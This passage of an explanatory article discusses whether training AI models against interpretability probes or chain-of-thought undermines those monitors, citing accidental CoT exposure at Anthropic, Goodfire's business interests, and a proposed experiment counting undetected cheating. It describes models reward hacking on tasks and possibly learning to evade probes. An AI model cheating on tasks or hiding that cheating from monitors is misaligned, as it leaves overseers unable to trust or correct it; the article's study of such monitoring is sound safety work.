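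A developer who reserves some interpretability tools for testing also needs to check that the tools' readings never reach the training process, because even a clear rule can fail in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that technical errors exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal, and that one of these errors went unnoticed for a long time. The reasoning of the earlier Opus 4 was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

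Goodfire has commercial reasons both to promote training on internals and to be careful with it. The company was valued at $1.25 billion in its February funding round and rents its tools to other AI developers, as Booth reports. Its investors include Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns *TIME*, the magazine that published Booth's article. Anthropic invested $1 million in 2025, according to IT之家. Goodfire benefits if customers believe that training on internals is safe. But it also develops probes for monitoring, which Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents as a way to catch cheating at scale. A training method that made such probes useless would damage that business. Habryka questioned whether the company would respond to evidence of risk, citing non-disparagement agreements with employees. McGrath replied that its standard contracts no longer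 include them.

### A test at larger scale

McGrath and Habryka disagree less about the research than their positions suggest. Both think separate tools for training and testing might help, and Habryka supports measuring how much, though not with Goodfire in charge. They disagree about whether developers will wait for the results.

Those measurements would need a model much closer to frontier size than any Goodfire had used by November 2026. Researchers could give two copies of the model the same tasks, some with hidden opportunities to cheat, and add a probe's score to the reward for only one copy. They could then count all the cheating in both copies and measure how much of it is detected by tools kept out of training. The critics would be right about that method if the probe-trained copy cheated less often but had more undetected cheating in total. If its undetected cheating were also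 lower, even on tasks that the model could rarely solve honestly, a blanket ban would be hard to defend.
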